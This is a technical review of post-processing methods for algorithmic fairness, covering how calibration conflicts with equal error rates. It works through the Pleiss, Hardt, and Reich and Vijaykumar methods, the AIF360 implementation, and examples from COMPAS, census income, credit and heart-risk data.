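Generalized error rates are averages of scores, so equalizing them doesn't equalize the error rates of decisions made at a cutoff. Suppose the institution in the example equalizes generalized false-positive rates and then flags everyone who scores 0.5 or more. In group 2, the 711 people who now score 0.35 fall below the cutoff, and only the 72 who kept a score of 0.8 are flagged. The group's ordinary false-positive rate drops from 7.7% to 2.2%, further from group 1's 20%, and the share of its positives that the decision misses rises from 42.9% to 83.5%.

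When the institution equalizes generalized false-negative rates instead, the 762 people in group 1 who lose their scores all get exactly 0.50. With a cutoff of 0.50, the institution flags all of them, so it misses 4.8% of group 1's positives and flags 81% of its negatives. With a cutoff of 0.51, it flags none of them, so it misses 81% of the positives and flags 4.8% of the negatives. Neither false-negative rate is close to group 2's 42.9%.

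*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) avoids this problem by designing the score for a particular cutoff. Its method searches for the most accurate calibrated score that produces the desired error rates at that cutoff. The method also withholds information, by giving the same score to people whose original scores differed, but some people benefit from this.

For instance, an institution could pool the 250 people in group 2 who score 0.8 with a random 250 of those who score 0.2. Half of these 500 people are positive, so a shared score of 0.5 is calibrated and reaches the cutoff. The decision then misses 28.6% of group 2's positives, down from 42.9%, but group 2's false-positive rate rises to 38.5%. Moving about 54 of group 1's high scorers into its lower pool would raise the share of positives missed in group 1 from 20% to the same 28.6%.

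Reich and Vijaykumar tested the idea on data from a large American household survey. They used answers from 2014 to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities in 2016. They then imagined a lender that approves only people with a score above about 0.9, and wanted creditworthy applicants with less education to have the same chance of a loan as those with more.

| | More education | Less education |
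|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy people approved, original score | 79.5% | 66.1% |
| Creditworthy people approved, adjusted score | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Other people approved, original score | 34.1% | 25.5% |
| Other people approved, adjusted score | 29.9% | 33.9% |

The adjusted score remained calibrated, the lender's loss rose by about 3%, and the mean squared error rose only from 0.072 to 0.073. The gap among people who weren't creditworthy changed direction but narrowed. Unlike the method of Pleiss and colleagues, this one helped creditworthy people in the worse-served group, but disadvantaged those in the other. The method requires knowing the lender's cutoff, and the same scores don't guarantee equal treatment by a second lender with a different cutoff. An extension covers a range of cutoffs but makes the score less accurate.

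### Income, heart disease and COMPAS

Pleiss and colleagues tried their method on three datasets. In each case they started with calibrated scores and used separate records to adjust them.

| | Income | Heart disease | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Women | Middle-aged adults | African American defendants |
| Group 2 | Men | Seniors | White defendants |
| Source of the scores | Random forest, neural network, support vector machine | Random forest, support vector machine | The existing tool |
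| Cost to equalize | False negatives | Both errors, with false negatives weighted three times as much | False positives |
| Result | Feasible, with higher error rates | Feasible, with little change | Infeasible |

The income experiment uses the Adult dataset, a standard test for fairness methods drawn from the 1994 US census. The models use 14 features, such as occupation, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. According to *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), 11% of the women in the data and 32% of the men earn more than that. Pleiss and colleagues chose to equalize false-negative rates because they imagined a recruiter whose tool underestimates women's salaries. This was feasible, but it widened the gap in false positives and raised the overall error rates.

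The paper shows these results only in graphs, averaged over the three models. The code released with it includes figures from a single run but doesn't name the dataset. The run's base rates, 70% and 89%, fit the income data if the positives are the people who earn *less* than $50,000. With high earners as the positives, as they are here, the generalized false-negative rates are almost equal, at 0.427 for men and 0.432 for women. The false-positive rates are 0.191 for men and 0.075 for women, so low-income men get scores more than twice as high, on average, as low-income women.

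This is an odd remedy for the recruiter's problem, because it equalizes the rates by making the tool underestimate high-earning men more. Women's scores don't change, so the tool underestimates high-earning women as much as before.

In the heart experiment, both errors matter, because a false alarm leads to unnecessary care and a missed case delays treatment. The weighted sum of the two error rates was nearly the same for both groups from the start, so the method barely had to change the predictions. Pleiss and colleagues call this their only experiment in which the approach could be considered viable.

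The success is less impressive than it sounds. The cost in this experiment counts errors per member of the group, so for calibrated scores it is proportional to V, which is also the mean squared error. The experiment therefore tested only whether the scores were about equally accurate for both groups, and the three-to-one weighting made no difference. The groups could still experience different kinds of errors, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge. The dataset also covers only 906 adults, and the researchers kept about 90 of them (10%) for the final evaluation, so a moderate difference between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed.

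For COMPAS, the goal was to equalize false-positive rates, which are higher for African American defendants. This was infeasible because even the base-rate predictor for white defendants has a lower generalized false-positive rate than COMPAS has for African American defendants.

ProPublica's table allows a rough check. If each defendant's score is the rearrest rate for their racial group and score band (low, or medium and high combined), the generalized false-positive rate for Black defendants is 0.475. A calibrated score for white defendants can't have a rate above their base rate, 0.394. To bring the rate for Black defendants down to 0.394, their score would have to be 23% of the way from the base-rate predictor to perfect prediction, and this simplified score is only 8% of the way. The full ten-point scale contains more information, but evidently not enough to reach 23%.

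False negative rates can't be equalized with these simplified scores either, because the rate is 0.553 for white defendants and can't be raised above 0.486 for Black defendants. Equalizing the sum of the two error rates is always feasible, though, and with the simplified scores it would require withholding scores from only about 13% of white defendants. Reich and Vijaykumar also kept COMPAS calibrated while removing the gaps in ordinary error rates at a single cutoff. Pleiss and colleagues therefore overstate the conflict when they conclude that calibration in this case is "completely incompatible with any error-rate constraints."

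Pleiss and colleagues recommend using more data or better features to improve the predictions for African American defendants. They call the classifier for those defendants h₂ here, but by their own definitions it is h₁. The difference matters because improving h₂, the classifier for white defendants, would not make the goal feasible.

### Objections to the method

Pleiss and colleagues raise two main objections to their own method. It equalizes the error rate only by making the score less accurate for one group, and it chooses the affected people at random. In a court, two defendants with identical records could therefore get different scores. The proof shows that no calibrated solution can avoid the extra errors. The unequal treatment within the group might be avoidable, but the researchers point out that a fairer distribution wouldn't reduce the number of errors, and each error would still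 harm the person it affects. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

Still, an institution that has to use a worse score for one group until it improves the other group's score has a strong reason to make that improvement, as lenders do in Hardt and colleagues' argument for equalized odds. But this incentive works only if the institution can get better data. In the meantime, the example suggests that the institution might have to ignore what it knows about most of a group, which would be hard to justify to a patient or a defendant.

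*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) uses the random selection as the starting point for a method based on SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Selecting people deliberately instead of at random could make individual decisions easier to justify, but it makes calibration harder to preserve. The people who are assigned the base rate as their score must be positive at that rate, and those who keep a given score must still be positive at the rate it indicates. Random selection meets both conditions automatically, but selection based on people's features may not.

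The paper appeared at NIPS 2017, where two of its three reviewers were positive, one of them calling the work very thorough. The third questioned its novelty, writing that extending the impossibility result to weighted costs was new but "not entirely surprising," since Kleinberg and colleagues had already established the basic conflict. This reviewer also asked why only the COMPAS experiment included a model trained to satisfy equalized odds.

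The same reviewer noted that if cost counts only false positives, an imperfect score could apparently have zero cost. This can't happen with calibrated scores, because neither generalized error rate can be zero unless the other is too. The researchers explain this in a footnote to the published paper. After they replied, the reviewer saw more value in their measurement of how much performance suffers, but still found the conclusions unsurprising.

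### The version in AIF360

Most people who use the method get it from AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit from IBM. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced the toolkit, lists the method among the toolkit's first nine algorithms as "calibrated equalized odds." The name is misleading because the method equalizes only one cost, while equalized odds requires equalizing two. The toolkit's current documentation also describes an "equalized odds objective," although it correctly lists the choices as false positives, false negatives or a weighted combination. The implementation supports exactly two groups. Users have to calibrate their scores beforehand because the software only preserves existing calibration.

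Unlike the paper, the source code of AIF360 (2018) computes α without checking whether the goal is feasible. If α exceeds 1, the software gives everyone in the better-served group the base rate, without warning that the costs are still unequal. With the simplified COMPAS scores, α would be about 3.4, so every white defendant would get the same score. At the default cutoff of 0.5, the software would predict that none of them would reoffend.

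The weighted option, which is the default, has a subtler problem. To count errors per member of the group, the code should multiply the false-positive rate by 1 − μ and the false-negative rate by μ. It multiplies both by 1 − μ, probably by mistake. For a calibrated score, (1 − μ) · c_fp equals μ · c_fn, so the result is

½ · (1 − μ) · (c_fp + c_fn) = ½ · (μ + 1 − μ) · c_fn = ½ · c_fn.

The default option in that release therefore equalizes only false negatives. In the example, the average error per person is already equal across the groups, so the correct formula would change nothing. The software would instead remove the scores of 76% of group 1.

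The software converts the new scores into yes-or-no predictions at a cutoff. Because of the problems described above, this may widen the gaps that users actually measure. The software also treats the favorable outcome as the positive one. For a court score, the favorable outcome is not reoffending, so someone who wants to repeat the COMPAS experiment has to select false negatives instead of false positives.

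Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, reviewed the online documentation of several fairness toolkits. For this method in AIF360, they found no description of the overall approach and no statement about whether it guarantees fairness.

Several later comparisons of fairness methods include the AIF360 version, but not all of them test what it is designed to do. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) repeats the description of the method as aiming for equalized odds, and runs it with all three costs. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) uses equalized odds as its main measure for every method. The AIF360 version can't equalize both error rates while base rates differ, so a poor result on that measure would not be surprising.

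*Through the Data Management Lens* is a better guide because it also reports the true-positive rate, which it set the method to equalize. It compares 18 versions of 13 methods on the Adult data, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, using logistic regression wherever a method needs an underlying model. Each version improved fairness on the measure it targeted, but its effect on other measures was unpredictable. Methods that adjust a finished model, including this one, were on average 2% to 5% less accurate than methods that change the data or the training for the same purpose, but they were fast and generally more robust to errors in the training data.

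The comparison also supports the complaint about unequal treatment of individuals. It counts the people whose prediction would change if only their group membership changed. Post-processing methods generally did worse on this test than other methods. This partly reflects a weakness of the test, since a model that never sees group membership passes automatically, however biased its other inputs are.

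The choice of which error rate to equalize can also work against a user's purpose. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* uses the method to equalize false-negative rates, on the grounds that finding people at risk matters more than avoiding false alarms. But the method doesn't change scores in the worse-served group, so it can't find more people at risk there. It replaces scores in the other group with that group's base rate. For an uncommon condition, the base rate will usually be below the cutoff, so the program would find fewer depressed people overall. Lowering the cutoff for the worse-served group would find more, and would leave the scores calibrated.

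## Equalizing both error rates

An institution that gives up calibration can make both error rates of its decisions equal across groups. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this by post-processing any finished model. Designing the decision rule requires only a count of positives and negatives at each score in each group, and applying it requires each person's score and group.

### The best point the groups can share

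Every decision rule gives a group one false-positive rate and one true-positive rate (one minus the false-negative rate). On a graph with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis, a perfect rule is at (0, 1). Flagging nobody puts the group at (0, 0), flagging everybody puts it at (1, 1), and flagging people at random puts it on the diagonal between those two points. In the earlier example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, a cutoff of 0.5 puts group 1 at (0.20, 0.80) and group 2 at (0.077, 0.571).

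An institution can reach other points with a lottery. If it flags a random half of group 1's high scorers, both rates halve and the group moves to (0.10, 0.40). If it flags all the high scorers and a random half of the low scorers, the group moves halfway toward (1, 1). The useful pairs of rates for group 1 therefore fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.20, 0.80) and (1, 1). A score with many values has a point for each cutoff, and these points form the ROC curve. Lotteries between cutoffs fill the area under the curve.

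Equal error rates require both groups to be at the same point, so the institution has to choose from the area the two triangles share. The upper edge of this area follows whichever group's edge is lower. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, an informative yes-or-no predictor can always be adjusted to give an informative one with equalized odds, but the result is no better than the weakest performance among the groups.

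In the example, the two edges that matter are

TPR = 4 · FPR for group 1, and

TPR = 0.536 + 0.464 · FPR for group 2.

The two groups' ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of 15.2% and a true-positive rate of 60.6%, so the false-negative rate is 39.4%. To reach this point, the institution flags a random 75.8% of group 1's high scorers and none of its low scorers. In group 2, it flags all the high scorers and a random 8.1% of the low scorers.

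| | Group 1, one cutoff | Group 2, one cutoff | Group 1, equalized | Group 2, equalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 250 | 379 | 311 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 7.7% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 42.9% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68.3% |
| Positives among unflagged people | 20% | 20% | 31.7% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 72.7% | 76.4% |

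Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 74.5%. Most of the loss is in group 1, where 121 high scorers lose their flags although about 97 of them are positive. Group 2 gains 61 flags, but only about 12 of those go to people who are positive. If a flag leads to treatment, sick people in group 2 are slightly better off, and those in group 1 are much worse off.

The crossing point is the most accurate choice, but it isn't always the least harmful. If a false positive does more than about three times as much harm as a false negative, the least harmful rule with equal error rates flags nobody. Without the equal-rates requirement, flagging high scorers would be worthwhile until a false positive did four times as much harm.

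Equalizing only the false-negative rate reduces accuracy less than equalizing both error rates. The institution can keep group 2's decisions unchanged and flag 71.4% of group 1's high scorers, so that it misses 42.9% of positives in both groups. Accuracy is then 75.7%, and precision stays at 80% in both groups because the institution flags only high scorers. The false-positive rates still differ, at 14.3% in group 1 and 7.7% in group 2.

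### When a lottery is necessary

For a score with many values, Hardt and colleagues' method uses up to two cutoffs per group. It flags everyone above the higher cutoff and nobody below the lower one, and randomly decides whether to flag each person in between. If the groups' ROC curves cross at a useful point, one fixed cutoff per group is enough. The curves in the example cross, but the score has only two values, so no cutoff produces the crossing point.

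*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that even when the lotteries equalize error rates between groups, they can give people with the same score different chances of being flagged depending on their group. In the example, a high scorer is certain to be flagged in group 2 but has a 75.8% chance in group 1.

### Why adjusting a finished model can be enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is each person's true probability of the outcome given their features and group, adjusting a model's decisions after training works as well as accounting for error rates during training.

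Suppose a complicated rule satisfies equalized odds. We can replace each person's features with those of a random member of the same group who has the same score, then apply the rule. People with the same score and group are equally likely to be positive, whatever their other features, so this swap leaves every error rate unchanged. The new rule uses only the score and the group, so post-processing can produce a rule at least as good.

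Real scores only approximate the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues bound the resulting loss by comparing the share of people above each cutoff under the real score and under the ideal one, separately for the positives and negatives in each group. If the largest difference is d and each error adds at most 1 to the loss, the extra expected loss is at most 2√2 · d. This is a weak guarantee, since a difference of 5 percentage points allows up to 14 more errors per 100 people.

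The alternative is to build the constraint into training. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) measure how far misclassified people are from the model's decision boundary and require this distance to be nearly uncorrelated with group membership, separately for false positives and false negatives. The trained model doesn't need to know anyone's group, which matters where the law forbids using that information or the institution doesn't have it. But the constraint only approximates equal error rates. On COMPAS data, it left gaps between groups of 3 percentage points in false positive rates and 11 in false negative rates, while Hardt and colleagues' method reduced both gaps to about 1 point but lost somewhat more accuracy.

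*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that many comparisons between the two approaches were unfair to post-processing. Researchers often compared methods that started from different models, or compared a method that required exact equality with one that allowed a gap. Cruz and Hardt take each constrained model and choose the group cutoffs that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This "unprocessing" shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

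The researchers trained 11,000 models, mostly on large census datasets. Post-processing the model with the most accurate scores matched or beat every other method they tested, whatever the size of the gap in error rates between groups. This is strong evidence for post-processing on tabular data when the institution may use group membership, but the experiments didn't include images or text.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates at one cutoff

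No single cutoff on the original scores produces the equalized decisions in the example. Reich and Vijaykumar ask whether an institution can issue new scores that are calibrated within groups and produce those decisions at a single cutoff. Here it can, as with the new test earlier, by setting each person's score to the share of positives among members of their group who received the same decision.

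| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged people | 0.80 | 0.683 |
| Score of everyone else | 0.317 | 0.200 |
| False-positive rate at a cutoff of 0.5 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| False-negative rate at a cutoff of 0.5 | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Generalized false-positive rate | 0.390 | 0.273 |
| Generalized false-negative rate | 0.390 | 0.507 |

The generalized rates still differ, as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues requires.

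This arrangement has a practical advantage over giving a decision-maker a separate cutoff for each group. A score of p means a risk of p in both groups, so someone who sees only the new score and the person's group, and wants to minimize the harm from errors, has no reason to treat the groups differently. If a false positive is k times as bad as a false negative, the best cutoff for everyone is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad.

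A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score and a cutoff c if and only if, in every group,

precision ≥ c, and the share of positives among unflagged people < c.

The conditions are necessary because flagged people all score at least c, so their average score, which equals precision when the score is calibrated, is at least c. The same reasoning applies to unflagged people, who all score below c. The conditions are sufficient because the institution can always construct a two-value score like the one in the table.

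For equal error rates, the first condition is hardest to meet in the group with the lower base rate, μ_L, and the second in the group with the higher base rate, μ_H. In terms of the common rates, they become

TPR / FPR ≥ c/(1 − c) · (1 − μ_L)/μ_L,

(1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR) > (1 − c)/c · μ_H/(1 − μ_H).

In the example, an informative solution exists for any cutoff above 0.317 and up to 0.683. With a higher cutoff, an institution could equalize the error rates and keep calibration only by flagging nobody. With a cutoff of 0.317 or lower, it could do so only by flagging everybody.

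Even these trivial solutions fail if the cutoff c is between the groups' base rates. Flagging nobody would require every score to be below c, but the average score in the group with the higher base rate is at least c. Flagging everybody would require every score to be at least c, but the average in the other group is below c. A nontrivial solution then exists only if the original score is informative enough, so better data can make the two standards compatible.

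COMPAS is a case of this kind. Reich and Vijaykumar count defendants who do *not* reoffend as positives, which makes the base rates 49% for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants. Their cutoff of 0.54 is between the two, but the ratings were informative enough for the method to work anyway.

### What the new scores leave out

Each new score is an average of old ones. Group 1's score of 0.317, for example, is the average for 121 people who used to score 0.8 and 500 who used to score 0.2. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that any calibrated score derived from another calibrated score is such an average, so the new score can't contain more information than the old one. In the example, the mean squared error rises from 0.160 to 0.186.

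Their algorithm first finds the common error rates with the lowest cost. Then, for each old score in each group, it chooses the probabilities of moving a person to each new score. To keep as much information as possible, it minimizes the average squared change in score while preserving calibration and the chosen error rates.

In group 1, this means pooling the 121 unflagged high scorers with only slightly more than 121 low scorers, which gives a shared score just under 0.5. The other low scorers keep 0.2. In group 2, the 61 flagged low scorers share a score of 0.5 with 61 high scorers, and the other high scorers keep 0.8. The decisions are the same as before, but the mean squared error is only 0.176.

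The more accurate scores put many people almost exactly at 0.5, so a small change in the cutoff would make the error rates unequal again. The two-value scores are less sensitive, giving the same decisions at any cutoff from just above 0.317 to 0.683. The extension for a range of cutoffs also avoids the problem by forbidding scores within the range.

Reich and Vijaykumar's lending experiment suggests that calibration may add little to an institution's losses once it has decided to equalize an error rate. The 3% rise in the lender's loss came entirely from equalizing approval rates for creditworthy people. Omitting sensitive features instead raised the loss by 14% and lowered approval rates for creditworthy people to 60.3% in the more educated group and 51.8% in the other. This comparison favors the new method, though, because omitting sensitive features removed more than half of the model's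 roughly 2,000 features, not just demographic ones.

The method also depends on the decision-maker not seeing the original scores, because the reported scores are calibrated but leave out some of what the institution knows. A lender who knew which people with a reported score of 0.317 really had an 80% risk would want to treat them differently.

### Decisions with equal precision

Equalizing the error rates made precision unequal in the example. An institution might prefer to keep precision equal, so that a flag means the same thing in every group. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method based on a single cutoff can equalize precision in general, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated within groups.

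The example with two scores can't show the problem, so here are two other groups of 1,000 with calibrated scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 0.9 | 300 | 100 |
| People who score 0.6 | 200 | 300 |
| People who score 0.2 | 500 | 600 |

A cutoff of 0.5 flags everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.9. Precision is 78% in group A but 67.5% in group B, where a larger share of the flagged people score only 0.6. In both groups, 20% of unflagged people are positive.

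*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* finds the most accurate decisions for which both of these shares are equal across groups. It requires both because groups with equal precision can still differ in the share of unflagged people who are positive. For example, the institution could raise group B's precision to 78% by flagging only 67 of the 300 people who score 0.6. But then 31% of group B's unflagged members would be positive, compared with 20% in group A.

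The method again uses a graph, this time with precision on one axis and the share of positives among unflagged people on the other. If the institution flags a share r of a group with base rate μ, then

μ = r · (precision) + (1 − r) · (share of positives among unflagged people).

For a fixed r, the possible pairs therefore lie on a line through (μ, μ). Flagging the highest scorers first, and breaking ties at the cutoff at random, gives the highest precision and the lowest share of positives among unflagged people. Mixing this rule with random flagging gives the remaining pairs on the line between that best pair and (μ, μ).

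Repeating this for every r gives the area of pairs achievable for the group. The institution needs a pair in the area shared by both groups, and the pair with the lowest loss is always on the boundary of that shared area. The boundary is made up of a limited number of simple curves, so the algorithm can go through them one by one and find the exact minimum by solving quadratic equations.

In the example, the most accurate solution leaves group B's decisions unchanged. Group A gets about 111 extra flags, which go to randomly chosen people who score 0.2. This lowers the group's precision to 67.5% and leaves the share of positives among its unflagged members at 20%. Accuracy falls from 77% to 73.7%. As with equal error rates, the institution achieves equality by making worse decisions for one group.

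The losses were smaller in three tests on real data. In the credit data, a positive is someone who doesn't default, so flagging someone means approving them.

| | Credit scores | COMPAS | Income in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | White / Black | White / Black | Men / women |
| Precision, ordinary cutoff | 91.0% / 78.5% | 66.1% / 68.1% | 79.6% / 76.0% |
| Positives among unflagged, ordinary cutoff | 19.8% / 12.9% | 32.7% / 36.2% | 17.3% / 14.0% |
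| Accuracy, ordinary cutoff | 88.2% | 66.3% | 81.9% |
| Precision, adjusted | 91.2% | 64.5% | 77.6% / 77.7% |
| Positives among unflagged, adjusted | 23.5% | 33.5% | 15.5% / 15.5% |
| Accuracy, adjusted | 86.8% | 65.6% | 81.7% |

The income test is the most realistic because it uses scores calibrated on training data and evaluates the decisions on new people. Over 100 random splits, the absolute gap averaged 0.5 percentage points in precision and 0.4 points among unflagged people. The COMPAS test is more of an illustration because its pooled probabilities are based on assumed, not measured, calibration within groups.

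The COMPAS result also shows that equal precision can make error rates less equal. The most accurate solution flags Black defendants with a rating of 5 or more, a lower cutoff than before, and uses a lottery for white defendants. The reported figures imply that the false-positive rate for Black defendants would rise from about 31% to about 42%, while the rate for white defendants would stay near 14%.

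The algorithm can instead search for the decisions closest to equalized odds that keep both shares equal. For COMPAS, this lowers accuracy only slightly, from 65.6% to 65.3%, but among people with the same outcome, a group's flag rate still differs from the overall rate by an average of 14.6 percentage points.

If the scores are miscalibrated by at most ε, each of the two shares that the method equalizes can still differ between groups by up to 2ε. The method also requires that all groups be able to reach the same pair of shares, which becomes less likely as the number of groups grows.

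### Leaving some cases undecided

Canetti and colleagues show that an institution can equalize both error rates across groups, along with precision and the share of positives among unflagged people, if it doesn't have to decide every case. It refers some people to another process, such as a more thorough investigation, and chooses them so that the distribution of scores among the remaining people is the same in each group.

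In the original example, half of group 1 and a quarter of group 2 score 0.8. If the institution refers 250 randomly chosen high scorers from group 1 and 250 randomly chosen low scorers from group 2, each group has 250 high scorers and 500 low scorers left. Both groups now have a base rate of 40%, so the conflict disappears. With a cutoff of 0.5, both groups have a precision of 80%, a false-positive rate of 11.1% and a false-negative rate of 33.3%.

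The error rates are equal only among the people the institution decides on. The referred quarter of each group still needs a decision, and those in group 1 are much more likely to be positive than those in group 2. Unless the other process predicts perfectly, the theorem applies again to the system as a whole. Referral is therefore most useful when the institution can afford a much more accurate assessment for the people it refers. In a hospital, this could be a definitive test that is too expensive to give everyone.

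## How large the conflict is in real data

When base rates differ, an imperfect score has to treat the groups unequally in some respect, but the size of the inequality depends on the data. For COMPAS it is close to its maximum. Elzayn and Goldin give a version of their identity for yes-or-no decisions, and ProPublica's table contains everything needed to fill it in:

v₁ · ΔPPV + v₀ · ΔFOR + (PPV − FOR) · (w₁ · ΔTPR + w₀ · ΔFPR) = MSE · (g₁ − g₀).

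Δ is the first group's value minus the second's, and FOR is the share of positives among unflagged people. The weights w₁ and w₀ are the same as before, and v₁ and v₀ are the equivalent weights for flagged and unflagged people. The mean squared error is for a score that assigns each person the share of positives among people with the same decision. In the table, a medium or high COMPAS score counts as a flag.

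| | Black defendants | White defendants | Share of total unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest among flagged people | 63.0% | 59.1% | 14.5% |
| New arrest among unflagged people | 35.0% | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| Flagged among people with a new arrest | 72.0% | 52.3% | 23.5% |
| Flagged among people without one | 44.8% | 23.5% | 32.4% |

Northpointe's argument rests on the first row and ProPublica's on the last two. The differences in error rates are several times larger, but the identity multiplies them by PPV − FOR, which is only 0.30 because COMPAS separates the two kinds of defendants weakly. Differences in what the score means therefore make up 44% of the total, and differences in error rates 56%.

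The total unfairness of the two-band version of COMPAS is 0.026, only about 9% less than the 0.029 of a useless score that is the same for every defendant. Halving the total would require halving the mean squared error.

### More information and more constraints

Elzayn and Goldin run experiments on four standard datasets. They predict rearrest in COMPAS, high income in Adult, credit risk in German Credit and whether a customer opens an account in Bank Marketing. They define groups by race in COMPAS, by sex in Adult and by age in the other two. No model uses group membership as an input, and Elzayn and Goldin recalibrate each model with isotonic regression on all groups together.

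The first experiment used logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, trained on more and more features. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness fell toward zero, closely following the identity. This agreement is expected because the identity is a theorem, but it shows that ordinary recalibration satisfies the theorem's assumption well enough in samples of this size. The theorem doesn't determine how the total divides between miscalibration and unequal error rates, and this division shifted as features were added. Some components changed sign, so a new feature can reduce the total while making one gap worse.

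The second experiment compared methods from two toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and to make the model less accurate, which increased the total. Elzayn and Goldin then added a penalty for unequal average scores to a logistic regression. As they raised the penalty, the error imbalance shrank, miscalibration grew and the total increased.

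When the penalty covered only positives, the gap among negatives also narrowed in some datasets, but in COMPAS it grew in the opposite direction. An institution that equalizes one error rate should therefore check the other on its own data. The paper presents all these results in graphs, which show the direction of the changes more clearly than their size.

### What a small tolerance allows

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable. They count the combinations of false-positive rate, false-negative rate and precision that satisfy Chouldechova's formula in both groups and keep every gap between the groups within the tolerance. The table shows the counts when one group's base rate is 50%.

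| Largest gap allowed | Other group at 50% | Other group at 40% | Other group at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 574 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 points | 1,538 | 106 | 12 |
| 5 points | 4,696 | 1,116 | 257 |
| 10 points | 13,500 | 8,264 | 2,269 |

Bell and colleagues consider the set of solutions quite dense when the tolerance is 5 points and base rates differ by less than 20 points. They note that differences of 10 to 15 points are common. More precise decisions also have more solutions. But the table also shows that, at the same tolerance, a 20-point difference in base rates eliminates about 95% of the combinations available when base rates are equal.

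The counts are only a rough guide. They include only whole percentages that satisfy the formula exactly, so they partly depend on which base rates give whole-number solutions. They also include combinations that no available model can achieve.

Meeting a tolerance can reduce accuracy, as the earlier example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 shows. Its base rates are 50% and 35%, and the original decisions are 80% accurate. The most accurate way to keep all three gaps within 5 points is to flag a random 77% of group 1's high scorers, all of group 2's high scorers and a random 3% of group 2's low scorers.

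| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| False-negative rate | 38.0% | 41.6% |
| Precision | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Positives among unflagged people | 31.0% | 20.0% |

These decisions meet the tolerance, but accuracy drops to 75.9%, not much better than the 74.5% under exactly equal error rates. Group 1's false-negative rate nearly doubles from its original 20%. The share of positives among unflagged people, which Bell and colleagues don't constrain, now differs by 11 percentage points between the groups.

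According to the identity, total unfairness in the example has risen from 0.0246 to 0.0280, and about two-thirds of it now comes from the unflagged people. The two results fit together because a tolerance lets an institution spread this total over several small gaps, or move it to something it doesn't measure. Elzayn and Goldin add that their identity explains why Bell and colleagues find more solutions for better models, which have less unfairness to distribute.

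Bell and colleagues derive an exact formula for a related problem, in which accuracy replaces precision. If the tolerance is γ and the base rates differ by d, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d².

With a tolerance of 5 points and the example's base rates, this share is 89%. It is so high because these three criteria barely conflict. If a decision has false-positive and false-negative rates of 20% in every group, it is 80% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates. We can therefore learn little about calibration from the formula.

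Bell and colleagues ran a test on 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, including Ukrainian school examinations and American census records. They used an optimization program to search for selections of a fixed number of people that kept all three gaps within the tolerance without reducing precision. They report that such selections exist, and that they are easier to find when the institution selects fewer people. However, the program used the true outcomes, so a model that has only people's features might not be able to find these selections.

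Selecting very few people also makes the groups' error rates similar almost automatically. If the institution in the example flagged only 2% of each group, it would catch at most 4% of positives in group 1 and 5.7% in group 2. The gap in false-negative rates couldn't exceed 6 percentage points, but the institution would miss nearly all positives in both groups.

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a more practical method, which adjusts a finished model's outputs to bring flag rates, error rates and precision closer together across groups at the same time. In the paper's experiments, the gaps in all three shrank with little loss of performance. The theorem allows this when the original decisions are worse than they need to be on several criteria.

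### Two corrections to one heart model

American guidelines recommend considering a statin when a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 7.5%, and more intensive treatment above 20%. Researchers applied both corrections to the same model of this risk, using data from 25,619 people in six long-running American studies. One version applied Platt scaling separately to Black women, Black men, other women and other men. Another retrained the model with a penalty for unequal error rates at the two cutoffs.

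| | Original model | Recalibrated by group | Penalty for unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Actual risk at a score of 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| Standard deviation of calibration error across groups, at 20% | 1.6 points | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |

The penalty reduced the standard deviation of false-positive rates across the four groups from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points at the lower cutoff, and the model ranked patients almost as well as before. But the scores no longer matched patients' actual risk, which the guidelines are based on. A patient with a score of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%, so a doctor who followed the guidelines would withhold intensive treatment from many people who should get it.

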